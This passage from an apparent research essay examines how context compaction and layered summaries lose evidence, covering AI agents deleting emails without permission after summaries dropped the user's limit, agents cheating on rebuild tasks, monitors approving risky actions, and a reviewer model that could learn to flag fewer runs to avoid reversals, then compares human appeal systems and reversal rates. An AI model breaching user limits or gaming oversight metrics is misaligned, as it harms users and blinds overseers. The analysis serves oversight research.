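In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. The user then wrote something like "continue", and in 30 sessions the agent deleted emails without permission. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept it, so in many of the other sessions the agent behaved properly without the instruction, perhaps by luck.

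In one of the failed sessions, the summary also restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. A reviewer who relied on that summary would think the agent was doing exactly what the user had asked.

The researchers then placed 15 rules in long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. The summarizers kept only 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules from real software projects. Summarizers kept far more rules when histories were short, about 90% in one set of 10,000-token sessions.

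A fact may be more likely to survive if it exists in more than one place. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, whereas a rule may exist only in the conversation. Wang and colleagues saw some rules survive because the agent had repeated them while working.

Summaries can lose safety rules even if the models writing them don't consider rules unimportant. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) argues that a summarizer without labels can't tell which sentences are safety rules, so it shortens them at the same rate as everything else. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that summaries single out safety information for removal, but shortening everything equally can still damage rules more than other content. A shortened account of 50 deletions still conveys roughly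 what happened, while "ask before deleting" is useless without the word "ask".

### What human deciders leave out

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) decides disability claims and publishes the most common reasons that federal courts give for sending them back. A typical file contains opinions from several doctors about what the claimant can still do. The judge who decides the claim must explain how persuasive those opinions are, including how well each doctor supported her opinion and whether it is consistent with the other evidence.

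These were some of the most common reasons in fiscal year 2025:

| Problem with the decision | Share of all reasons cited |
|---|---|
| Inadequate explanation of how well a doctor supported an opinion | 10.8% |
| Inadequate reasons for a finding about the claimant's symptoms | 9.9% |
| Inadequate explanation of an opinion's consistency with other evidence | 8.6% |
| Inadequate explanation for finding an opinion persuasive | 7.0% |
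| Inadequate explanation of the support for the agency's own earlier medical findings | 3.8% |
| No mention or discussion of a medical opinion | 3.0% |

All of these rows except the one about symptoms concern how medical opinions or findings were handled, and together they make up a third of the reasons cited. But failing to mention an opinion accounts for only 3%. Much more often, the decision mentions the opinion but doesn't adequately explain what the judge made of it. This resembles the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described, because the next reader gets a conclusion without enough of its basis.

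The pattern is old. Every year from 2010 through 2020, the most common reason was that a judge had rejected the opinion of the claimant's own doctor without adequate explanation. This accounted for 13% to 17% of reasons cited. The category has since left the top ten, as newer categories about support and consistency have become more common.

Complete omissions are more prominent at the Appeals Council, the SSA body that reviews judges' decisions before a claimant can go to court, than in the courts. In fiscal year 2024, the latest year in SSA's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC*, evidence that the judge had not considered or formally added to the file made up 4.6% of the reasons for remands. Medical opinions that the judge had not identified or discussed made up another 3.1%. The Council may catch many of the most obvious omissions, leaving the courts with more disputes about explanations.

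The Board of Veterans' Appeals makes similar mistakes. Failures to address an issue or argument made up a quarter of its recorded errors, although GAO found that the largest category, at 31%, was unnecessarily sending cases back for more work. When the court sends Board decisions back, about three-quarters of its reasons concern inadequate explanations.

All these figures describe errors that someone caught, so they exclude any omission that neither the claimant nor a reviewer noticed. Courts see only the cases that claimants bring, and lawyers raise the arguments most likely to win. The Board's reviewers count only "undebatable" errors. SSA's percentages are shares of reasons, not of cases, and cover only the ten most common reasons.

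A missing explanation also doesn't prove that the judge ignored the evidence, since she may have read the doctor's letter carefully and written too little about it. These figures don't isolate the effect of repeated summarizing either, because judges are supposed to work from the full file. But they do suggest that replacing models with people would not by itself preserve the reasons behind a conclusion.

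The table brings together the kinds of evidence that seem most vulnerable and the mistakes that their loss can cause.

| Kind of evidence | How it is lost | What the decider then gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | A rewrite turns a possibility into a plain statement | Treats a guess as a finding |
| Verification status | A summary drops the warning or separates it from the claim | Approves something that nobody checked |
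| Sources of claims | Names and quotations disappear while the claim remains | Can't judge the source or ask the right person |
| Limits set by the user | A summary keeps the task and drops the conditions on it | Mistakes a breach for assigned work |
| Objections and weaker arguments | More prominent points take up the space | Assumes that nobody disagreed |
| Reasons for a conclusion | The writer passes on the conclusion with little explanation | Accepts a judgment without being able to test it |
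| Documents or issues that nobody discussed | The first decision or summary never mentions them | Decides without evidence that was in the record |

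## Whether stronger models or better formats stop the loss

Many of the worst losses described so far came from small or old models, so one response is to wait for better ones. Developers are also training models to summarize their own work. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a way to include compaction in an agent's training, so that its summaries can improve along with the rest of its work. If such methods succeed, layered review could become much safer without a change in design.

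The opposing view is that even if better models stop losing evidence on today's material, they will lose it on harder material, as Liu found in the games with hidden rules. If companies give agents longer and more complicated tasks as models improve, the logs will also become harder for reviewers to summarize.

So far the optimists have good evidence about copying. The evidence about choosing what to keep is much more mixed.

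### Passing on twelve facts

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested message formats and model strength together. Each test began with a short brief handing over a task, such as a software migration, with twelve invented facts that included who owned the task, how many days remained and what was forbidden. A model rewrote the brief in a particular format and passed it to a fresh copy of itself, which saw only that message and rewrote it for the next copy, and so on for six messages in all. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

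When DeepSeek-v4-flash did the rewriting, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six messages in every format. Most of the small loss happened when the model first converted the brief. In a further test, each copy of the model also had to identify the most urgent part of the task before passing the brief on. This made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed the share of surviving facts by less than two percentage points. A weak model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82% of the facts after six messages, depending on the format.

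DeepSeek also answered the questions, so Zeng checked the results without a model, by measuring the share of facts that survived in their original wording. The table gives this share for the weak model and for a second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro.

| Format | Strong model, after 1 message | Strong model, after 6 | Weak model, after 1 message | Weak model, after 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 81.5% |
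| Ordinary prose | 96.4% | 95.1% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON, a structured data format, with six fixed headings | 99.9% | 100% | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Lines giving a subject, a relation and an object | 98.7% | 98.8% | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Lines giving a label and a value | 90.6% | 90.7% | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The strong model's lower score on the last row probably comes mostly from harmless rewording, since DeepSeek's answers in that format recovered about eight points more than the wording count.

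Format made little difference to the strong models but a large difference to the weak one, which had trouble converting prose into a rigid structure. The weak model lost about 16% of the facts in its first JSON message, compared with 5% in the carefully worded prose. But the JSON messages lost only four more points over the next five steps, while ordinary prose lost almost 17. Zeng suggests that fixed headings help because they give each fact a set place in every message. Only one of the formats had fixed headings, though, so the model's familiarity with JSON could also explain the result.

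This may be why the fixed-section ledgers that Nagarajan and colleagues tested kept less detail than prose ones. Their writer may have lost detail when converting the log into a rigid form, and the ledgers were never rewritten afterward, so the form had no chance to prevent later losses. For a real chain, Zeng recommends choosing the format to suit the weakest model in it.

### Copying an error perfectly

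Zeng also tested what happens to a mistake by having a program replace the task owner's name with a plausible wrong one after the third message in the weak model's chains. The altered and unaltered versions then continued separately for three more messages. The wrong name survived in 83% to 100% of the altered chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived in 86% to 100% of the unaltered ones. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

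Faithful transmission delivers a message unchanged, so formats that protect facts from change also preserve any errors already in the message. Noticing and correcting those errors requires some other source of information.

Zeng acknowledges that no model could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief indicated who owned the task. The experiment included no errors that a careful model could have noticed, such as a deadline before the start date. Zeng also planted errors only in the weak model's chains. A strong model, which loses almost nothing, would presumably pass on an undetectable error even more reliably.

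In the storage example, suppose the first reviewer overlooks entry 347 and writes "Approval: given by colleague" under a fixed heading. Strong models could pass that line on unchanged through any number of layers, and the final reviewer would still believe somebody had confirmed the approval.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found a similar limit in tests of AI memory. When a memory kept a wrong conclusion but not the evidence behind it, none of the stronger models tested could recover from the error. Stronger models helped most when the memory had kept part of the working. This supports a narrower version of the optimistic view, that better models get more out of partial evidence. For example, if the summary mentioned that the approval came from a note in the task file, a strong reviewer might become suspicious where a weak one would not.

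### What the instructions ask for

Zeng told every model to pass on the complete brief. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked only for "the important parts" of their library story, and about two-thirds of its details were lost. They also used a different model, a different text and many more steps, so the two results are only roughly comparable. Another experiment changed only the instruction.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) is mainly about whether simulated societies of AI agents behave like human ones. The researchers repeated several earlier experiments, including a telephone game in which 15 agents passed on a text in their own words. The original instructions were to do this "as accurately as possible". The researchers ran 100 chains with that phrase, 100 without it and 100 with instructions to be as inaccurate as possible.

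Without the phrase, the meaning drifted from the original significantly faster. These chains did not differ significantly from those in which the model was asked to be inaccurate, although the measurements may have been too noisy to separate the two. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and a current model might be accurate without being asked to be. Still, a high score in a telephone game evidently depends partly on what the experimenter asks for.

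A reviewer can't use Zeng's instruction to keep every fact, because cutting 400 log entries to 20 lines means leaving most of them out. Zeng's briefs were already short, and no message had to be shorter than the one before. Zeng says that chains meant to compress or transform content face a different task.

The near-perfect scores therefore show that strong models rarely lose a fact by accident when they are told to keep it. We can infer much less about whether the models would recognize that entry 347 should get one of the 20 lines.

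### Strong models that have to choose

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested stronger models in a situation closer to this one. In one set of runs, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating: they could not copy the original, use the internet or submit anything derived from it. The agents compacted their contexts as they worked, and the prompt for each summary included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

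GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of the models, omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and it omitted all three in 80% of summaries. GPT-5.4 omitted an average of 1.76. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 and never omitted all three.

This is probably the best evidence that the loss shrinks as models improve, but the averages may exaggerate the differences between models. They cover every summary in a run, and some models summarized more often than others. Later summaries had lost more, with an average of 0.92 rules missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. Some agents had also started cheating before they wrote any summary, and the researchers note that an agent in that position has little incentive to restate the rule it is breaking. A separate reviewer wouldn't have that reason to leave the rule out.

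Comparing the two OpenAI models shows that task scores can hold steady even when summaries lose information. On a different benchmark, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 when it summarized rarely and 0.38 when it summarized often. GPT-5.4's scores did not fall with more summaries, but its summaries in the program-building runs still dropped more than half of the rules. A company that judged summaries only by whether its agents could still do their work would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.4 had solved the problem. Training models to summarize could also leave these omissions uncorrected if the reward depends only on finishing the task.

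The researchers also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which people gave agents instructions as they worked. The summaries kept 81% of the 269 instructions. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A required heading for prohibitions, like the one in Zeng's JSON format, might help, but the summarizer would still have to recognize which instructions belonged under it.

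All these models now have stronger successors, which may well drop fewer rules. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that large improvements are possible, but losing a sixth of the rules is still a lot for a safety system when there are only three and they are short and explicit.

### Losses that no model could prevent

Faults in the software that prepares a model's input remove some evidence before the model can judge it. These losses are easy to mistake for bad judgment by the model.

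Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, measured a loss of evidence in their organization's system for answering questions from stored documents. A search step selects relevant passages, and a packing step fits them into the model's input. For 221 of 250 answerable questions, the search step selected a passage containing the answer text. The packing step then cut that text in 118 of those cases, so the model never saw it. After the developers repaired the packing step, the text reached the model's input in all 221 cases.

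The count could include accidental matches, such as an answer of "6" found inside "16". In a stricter count, the old packing had lost the answer in 130 of 219 cases, and the repaired version kept it in all 219. Ozturk and Aydiner measured only whether the text was present, so they don't know how much the repair improved the answers.

*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes a fault in the summarizing step. The software requested summaries too long for the available context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The software then used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated work they had already done, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Training kept running and producing scores despite the fault.

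A stronger model can't use a passage that never reaches it, and the packing repair recovered every passage without a stronger model. An observer who saw only the results might still have blamed the models for poor reading or bad memory. Engineers can distinguish the two kinds of loss by comparing the material selected for a reviewer with the input it received. If entry 347 was in the input but is missing from the summary, the reviewer's judgment was at fault. If it never reached the input, changing the reviewer or its instructions will not help.

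In comparisons between models, a new model with a larger context window may seem to have better judgment only because the software cuts less of its input.

### What later stages do with damaged evidence

A strong reviewer higher up might notice that evidence is missing and recover it. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested this with 60 cases based on a US database of consumer complaints. Each case came in four versions: a clean one, a compressed one that could lose details, one with required parts missing, and one with conflicting information. One model, GLM-5.2, first made a decision, then audited the evidence and the decision, and then ran an escalation stage meant to rescue cases with damaged evidence.

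The table shows how often decisions and audits were well-formed, meaning that software could read them in the required format. The last two columns count only well-formed outputs.

| Evidence | Well-formed decisions | Well-formed audits | Audits that detected damage | Escalations that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 48 of 48 | 0 of 43 |
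| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 41 of 41 | 0 of 32 |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 52 of 52 | 0 of 37 |

The audit results give reason to hope that later reviewers will notice omissions. All 30 well-formed audits of clean evidence gave a positive judgment, so the auditor wasn't simply objecting to everything. But Rahman has not released the prompts or the model's responses, so it is hard to know how obvious the damage was. A fluent three-line summary that lacks entry 347 may look complete. Six of the 141 audits that detected damage also contained what the scoring counted as false assurance.

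In Rahman's experiment, detecting the damage never led to recovery. However, Rahman did not test an escalation stage that could retrieve more evidence or ask a person. Without a new source, reporting that the evidence is inadequate may be the right response. The scores also came from the model's own outputs, with no independent check by people. The experiment supports the idea that detection and recovery need separate mechanisms more than it supports the idea that escalation can't work.

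The reviewers also produced well-formed outputs more often from damaged evidence than from clean evidence. The increases for cases with missing parts were small enough to be chance, and the rate for clean evidence was low, so it had plenty of room to rise. Even so, a company that monitored only the format of the outputs would have thought this system was working better after it lost evidence.

### A test that could settle the disagreement

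Researchers could test the two views by asking the same strong models to select facts, rather than copy them, over two to four layers. The test should use real review files whose decisive facts the researchers already know. These might be logs from agent incidents that investigators have since explained, or benefit claims that a court sent back because the decision ignored a particular document.

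A second group of chains could start from short lists of facts taken from the same files, with instructions to copy everything. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the loss comes from having to choose what to keep. The researchers would also need to record each model's exact input, so they don't mistake a fault in packing the input for poor judgment. They should score the final verdict as well as the surviving facts, since Hu's stronger summarizer kept nearly all the words about verification, but monitors still approved many risky actions.

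The difficulty of the files matters most. If every decisive fact is obvious by itself, strong models may keep nearly all of them, and the optimists will seem to be right. Some files should therefore resemble the storage run, where the agent edits its own task file in entry 58 and the edit looks routine until a reviewer learns from entry 347 why it matters. The researchers could repeat the test with each new generation of models. The optimists would be right if losses fell on the hard files as well as the easy ones. If losses disappeared from the easy files but stayed high on the hardest ones that the models could solve with the full record, waiting for better models would not be enough.

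## What appeal reversal rates can and cannot show

Building a test from files with known answers takes time. Many organizations already have the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a higher body changes, and it looks like an easier substitute. A low rate seems reassuring because higher bodies should often overturn lower reviewers if those reviewers are losing a lot of evidence.

The reversal rate is a poor substitute for a direct measure of lost evidence because higher bodies review only some decisions, and people don't choose at random which to appeal. The rate also measures how often decisions are overturned, not whether officials considered all the evidence. An official can overlook a doctor's letter and still reach the right result, and a tribunal can overturn the decision of an official who read every page of the file.

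### A worse system with a better rate

Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions. System A gets 100 of them wrong, and people appeal 30% of its wrong decisions and 2% of its right ones. That makes 48 appeals, 30 against wrong decisions and 18 against right ones. The appeal body overturns 90% of the wrong decisions it sees and 10% of the right ones, so System A's reversal rate is 60%.

System B gets 200 decisions wrong, twice as many as System A. People appeal only 5% of System B's wrong decisions, perhaps because its decision letters are too brief to show what the official overlooked. The other rates are the same for both systems, so System B has 26 appeals and a reversal rate of 41%, which makes it look better than System A.

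The table adds a System C, which also gets 200 decisions wrong. The figures are averages, so some include fractions.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of wrong decisions that people appeal | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Share of right decisions that people appeal | 2% | 2% | 2.25% |
| Appeals | 48 | 26 | 48 |
| Reversals | 28.8 | 10.6 | 28.8 |
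| Reversal rate | 60% | 41% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 73 | 191 | 173 |

Systems A and C have the same number of appeals and the same number of reversals, so nobody could tell them apart from their appeal statistics. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, and w and r are the shares of wrong and right decisions that people appeal, then:

reversal rate = (0.9 × e × w + 0.1 × (1 − e) × r) / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

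The number of appeals gives a second equation, but there are three unknowns. Even someone who knew exactly how accurate the appeal body was could work out only that 30 of the 48 appeals were against wrong decisions. The system therefore made at least 30 errors, and it could have made hundreds more. Dividing reversals by all 1,000 decisions doesn't help, since that gives 2.9% for System A and 1.1% for System B.

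### Which cases people appeal

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein modeled this kind of selection in lawsuits. In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and if the estimates are close, they settle to save the cost of a trial. Obvious cases therefore tend to settle, and trials mostly involve borderline disputes. In the simplest version, plaintiffs win about half of the trials, whether they deserved to win a tenth or nine-tenths of all disputes.

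The predicted win rate of one-half depends on strong assumptions, including that both sides have equal stakes and can judge the case about equally well. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that almost any win rate is possible when one side knows more than the other. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in 2014 that scholars had become too pessimistic about learning from win rates, because selection weakens the effect of a change in the law on the win rate but doesn't remove it.

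Benefit claims fit Priest and Klein's original assumptions badly. A claimant may have most of her income at stake, while the agency has one case among thousands. There is no particular reason to expect a reversal rate near 50%, and the rates below run from 36% to 95%. Priest and Klein's argument that disputed cases differ from undisputed ones holds up better.

Narrow comparisons of appeals can still help diagnose whether an appeal system works, although they don't give the share of decisions that are wrong. *Reviewing Administrative Review* uses data on millions of cases to compare judges in the same hearing office, some of whom grant fewer claims than their colleagues. If appeals effectively limit judges' discretion, claimants should appeal the harsher judges' decisions more often, the higher body should reverse those decisions more often, and the harsher judges should grant more claims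 after a reversal.

### Few appeals and many reversals

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. When the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal, first to the insurer.

The newest figures, from the health policy organization KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), cover six large insurers. In 2025, these insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. But the rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected all of them or received none.

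The 2024 figures are more useful because they include the counts. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers decided 52.8 million requests and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million. People appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. That is roughly 380,000 reversals, or about 9% of all denials. Nobody appealed about 3.6 million denials.

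If every reversal corrected an error and every unappealed denial was right, insurers were wrong in about 9% of denials. If the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers were wrong in about 81%. The appeal figures don't show where in this range the true rate falls. Even 9% could overstate the insurers' mistakes, because some doctors may have left necessary documents out of the first request and supplied them on appeal.

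The two years' figures also do not show that insurers improved in 2025, because the later rate covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrollment.

The contrast between types of care closely resembles the worked example. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) describes a study in which the US health department's inspector general examined decisions that 19 insurers made in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

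KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports a much higher denial rate, 65%, for long-term care hospitals, which treat patients who are still seriously ill. Yet HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that the same insurers overturned only 36% of the appealed denials. Judged by reversal rate, denials for nursing facilities would seem much more worrying than denials for these hospitals. That might be correct if most of the hospital denials were justified. But the insurers may have applied the same overly strict standard to both the original requests and the appeals, in which case the lower reversal rate is a bad sign.

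A high reversal rate can mean that the appeal stage is working. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this prospect may lead insurers to look more closely at their own denials. Two other kinds of US insurance that KFF examined have no such automatic step, and their insurers overturned only 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025.

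### What tribunals hear that the file lacked

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a UK benefit that helps people with the extra costs of a long-term disability. A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. From April to June 2026, tribunals overturned 67% of the PIP decisions they considered at a hearing, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

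That figure is easy to misread as an error rate. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made from January 2021 to December 2025 and counts appeals up to March 2026. It separates first decisions from reviews of existing awards.

| | First decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Share that claimants appealed | 7% | 4% |
| Share of appeals that ended because DWP changed its decision before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
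| Reversal rate at hearings | 65% | 80% |
| Hearing reversals as a share of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

Award reviews that reach a hearing are reversed at a higher rate, but a smaller share of all award review decisions is reversed at a hearing. The shares of decisions reversed may rise because some appeals are unfinished.

The third row shows another kind of selection. DWP can drop its defense of a decision before the hearing, and it did so in almost half of the appeals about award reviews. These concessions don't count towards the reversal rate, even though they changed the decision in the claimant's favor. If DWP conceded more of its weakest cases, the tribunal's reversal rate could fall without any improvement in the original decisions.

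The best official evidence on why tribunals overturn PIP decisions comes from Davies's *Personal Independence Payment* (2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament. It gives one main reason for each reversal, taken from the tribunals' decision notices.

| Main reason for the reversal | 2014 | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2023, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing oral evidence | 75% | 50% | 43% | 26% | 37% |
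| A different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 14% | 26% | 41% | 58% | 56% |
| Convincing documents supplied at the appeal | 6% | 9% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Other | 4% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

Oral evidence accounts for 11,800 reversals in the first nine months of 2023. A claimant might tell the tribunal that she can walk to the shop but then has to lie down for the afternoon. If nobody wrote that down earlier, a second official could read the whole file without learning it. Better summaries would not help, because the information was missing before anyone wrote a summary, and someone would have to ask her for it.

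In more than half of the 2023 reversals, though, the tribunal had substantially the same facts as DWP but interpreted them differently. Some of these cases may involve a detail in the file that the first official missed, but the category doesn't separate oversights from differences of judgment. A PIP reversal rate of 67% therefore can't mean that two-thirds of the disputed decisions involved lost evidence.

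The categories are also rough. Davies warned that the figures were unpublished and that a single reason might not give the full story. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* cites another DWP release, which attributed 34% of reversals in 2019/20 to oral evidence and 32% to different conclusions on the same facts. The second figure is lower than Davies's figure for either 2019 or 2020. An older analysis of pilot data from before PIP began attributed 40.5% of successful appeals to oral evidence. According to DWP's *Freedom of Information request 3183/2013* (2013), the analysis said this could reflect different approaches to deciding cases. A tribunal may therefore sometimes cite what a claimant said when it mainly disagreed with DWP about whom to believe.

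People also disagree about whether a reversal based on new testimony counts as a mistake by the first official. Prager, in *Lapse of Judgment?*, a 2025 report for the think tank Policy Exchange, argues that appeals have become a second assessment where claimants introduce new evidence. He wants tribunals to decide only whether the first decision was correct on the evidence available then. The Justice Gap's news article *50,000 benefit decisions overturned without any new evidence* instead treats the oral evidence behind many reversals as something DWP could have obtained itself. Both views can be right, since an official may reason well from a file that lacks the most important fact. Prager's standard would judge that official fairly, but it would hide DWP's failure to gather the evidence.

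In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants during reconsideration, by telephone or in writing, to collect more evidence before any appeal. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23% in January of that year to 39% in December. The share of tribunal reversals that depended on oral evidence then fell from 43% in 2019 to 26% in 2020. This is consistent with officials hearing some of the testimony sooner, but the pandemic disrupted the whole system in 2020, and DWP had no comparison group. By early 2026 the share of reconsiderations that changed an award had fallen to 26%.

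### Why a remand isn't a reversal

US Social Security disability cases show how much a reversal rate depends on what counts as a reversal. In most successful court appeals, the judge sends the case back to the Social Security Administration, where the claimant may still lose.

Wiki Law School's *Social Security/Judicial Review of Agency Decisions* breaks down about 18,000 appeals that federal trial courts resolved in 2016. The courts upheld SSA's decision in 42% of them, dismissed 8% on procedural grounds and returned at least 50% to the agency. They ordered SSA to pay benefits in only 2%. Claimants therefore succeeded in about half of the appeals if another chance counts as success, but in only 2% if success means a court order to pay benefits. Courts have often sent cases back because SSA had not explained its decision adequately, and the agency can reach the same result with a better explanation.

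A remand doesn't always mean that a judge found a fault, either. In around 15% of court appeals, SSA's lawyers ask for the case back before the court considers it (Bourns and Sheffner, *Social Security Litigation in Federal Courts*, 2017). These voluntary remands are similar to the PIP appeals that DWP concedes before a hearing. But the US remand rate includes voluntary remands, while the UK tribunal reversal rate leaves out conceded appeals, so comparing the two rates would be misleading.

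Dividing one year's remands by that year's new cases doesn't give a remand rate, because cases can wait in court for months or years. The Social Security Administration's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed* lists 9,457 remands and 15,098 new cases for fiscal year 2025, a ratio of 63%. But many of the cases remanded that year were filed earlier, and many of those filed that year have no outcome yet.

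Dividing a year's remands by the new cases filed that year doesn't show what share of cases courts send back. In fiscal year 2022, courts sent back 14,856 cases and claimants filed 12,789, a ratio of 116%, but a true remand rate can't exceed 100%. The year before, the ratio was 40%, with 8,200 remands and 20,380 new cases, and courts' view of SSA's work probably didn't change that much in a year. A proper rate would divide remands by all the cases courts finished in the same period, or follow one year's new cases until every one had ended.

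*A Study of Social Security Disability Litigation in the Federal Courts* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2016) is the most thorough study of these cases. It was written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure. Bourns and Sheffner, who summarized it for judges, report an overall remand rate of 45%. Rates in individual court districts ranged from 21% to 76%, although the Social Security Administration runs a single national program.

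Some of this variation comes from the courts. A district's regional circuit accounts for about 45% of the variation between districts, and circuits differ in how they interpret disability law. Gelbach and Marcus also suspected that some SSA hearing offices send weaker decisions to court than others, but they didn't have enough data to test this. A district's 76% rate therefore doesn't show how much is due to bad decisions and how much to a demanding court.

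They concluded that a substantial remand rate would probably persist even if SSA and the courts were both doing their jobs adequately. An SSA judge has to produce 500 to 700 decisions a year, while many federal judges and their clerks can spend far longer on a case than everyone at SSA combined. SSA judges may also grow skeptical after seeing the same doctor describe many patients in the same words, while a federal judge who sees fewer cases may not notice the repetition. The higher reviewer then has more time but less experience, so its disagreement doesn't prove that the lower reviewer was wrong.

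### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Most of these figures concern people who knew that a decision had gone against them. People don't appeal decisions in their own favor, so the 48.7 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved in 2024 led to no appeals, even if insurers should have refused some of them. An agency can sometimes challenge a higher body's ruling in the claimant's favor, but SSA needs approval from many officials to do this in court. Bourns and Sheffner report that it filed only one such appeal in 2014.

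Agent logs make this problem much worse. In the storage example, if a summary drops entry 347, the run passes and the team that uses the agent has no reason to appeal, whereas the team has good reason to appeal if the summary drops entry 212.

Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 runs, wrongly flag 40 and wrongly pass another 40. Teams contest half of the wrong flags and no other flags, and a senior reviewer overturns 18 of those 20. The reversal rate is 90%, and the company learns of 18 mistakes, all of them false alarms. If the reviewers had wrongly passed 400 runs instead of 40, the appeal figures would be the same. The company might learn of some of the missed cases from the damage they caused, but not from the appeals.

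Users appealed about 3.5% of Anthropic's account bans in the first half of 2026. But no one appeals when the company fails to ban an account that it should have banned.

Using the reversal rate as a target could make oversight less safe. The third test in *Reviewing Administrative Review* checks whether judges grant more claims after a reversal to avoid another one. A reviewer model penalized for reversals during training might similarly learn to avoid them. If only flags can be reversed, the easiest way to reduce reversals is to flag fewer runs.

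### What a random sample can estimate

A company can choose decisions at random and have someone decide each case again from the record, rather than relying on appeals. Every decision then has the same chance of being chosen, including those nobody would have appealed.

Suppose fresh reviewers are exactly as accurate as the appeal body in the worked example, overturning 90% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. In a typical random sample of 100 decisions, they would overturn 18 from System A and 26 from System B. The worse system now looks worse. Both figures are too high, because they include right decisions that the reviewers wrongly overturned, but anyone who knows how accurate the reviewers are can correct for this:

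error rate = (share overturned − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1)

The formula gives 10% for System A and 20% for System B, which are the true rates. The results of any one sample would vary by chance, so it takes more than 100 cases to tell the two systems apart reliably.

The estimate depends heavily on the reviewers' standards, because random sampling prevents bias in which cases they see but doesn't ensure that they review them properly. The Board of Veterans' Appeals also sampled at random, and its accuracy rates stayed above 90% because reviewers counted so few things as errors.

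SSA can also sample a judge's closed decisions whether or not the claimant appealed, as Bourns and Sheffner describe. It does this in "focused reviews" of judges whose results are unusual, such as those who grant very few claims. Such a review can show what a particular judge is doing wrong. But because SSA picks judges with unusual results, their error rate can't be used to estimate the whole agency's.

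| Question | Appeals | Fresh review of a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| How many decisions are wrong? | Can give a minimum, if the appeal body's accuracy is known | An estimate, by the reviewers' standard |
| How many wrong decisions favored the person or agent concerned? | Almost no information | An estimate |
| Did a rare, serious mistake happen? | Possibly, if someone affected notices | Probably not, unless the sample is very large |
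| How often did a summary omit relevant evidence? | Only what emerges in contested cases | An estimate, if reviewers compare each summary with the record |
| What evidence did nobody record? | Some of it, if the claimant supplies it | None, unless reviewers ask people |

Appeals have an advantage over random sampling for rare mistakes. If one run in 10,000 involves a serious breach, a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including it. A person harmed by the breach can appeal even if the sample misses it.

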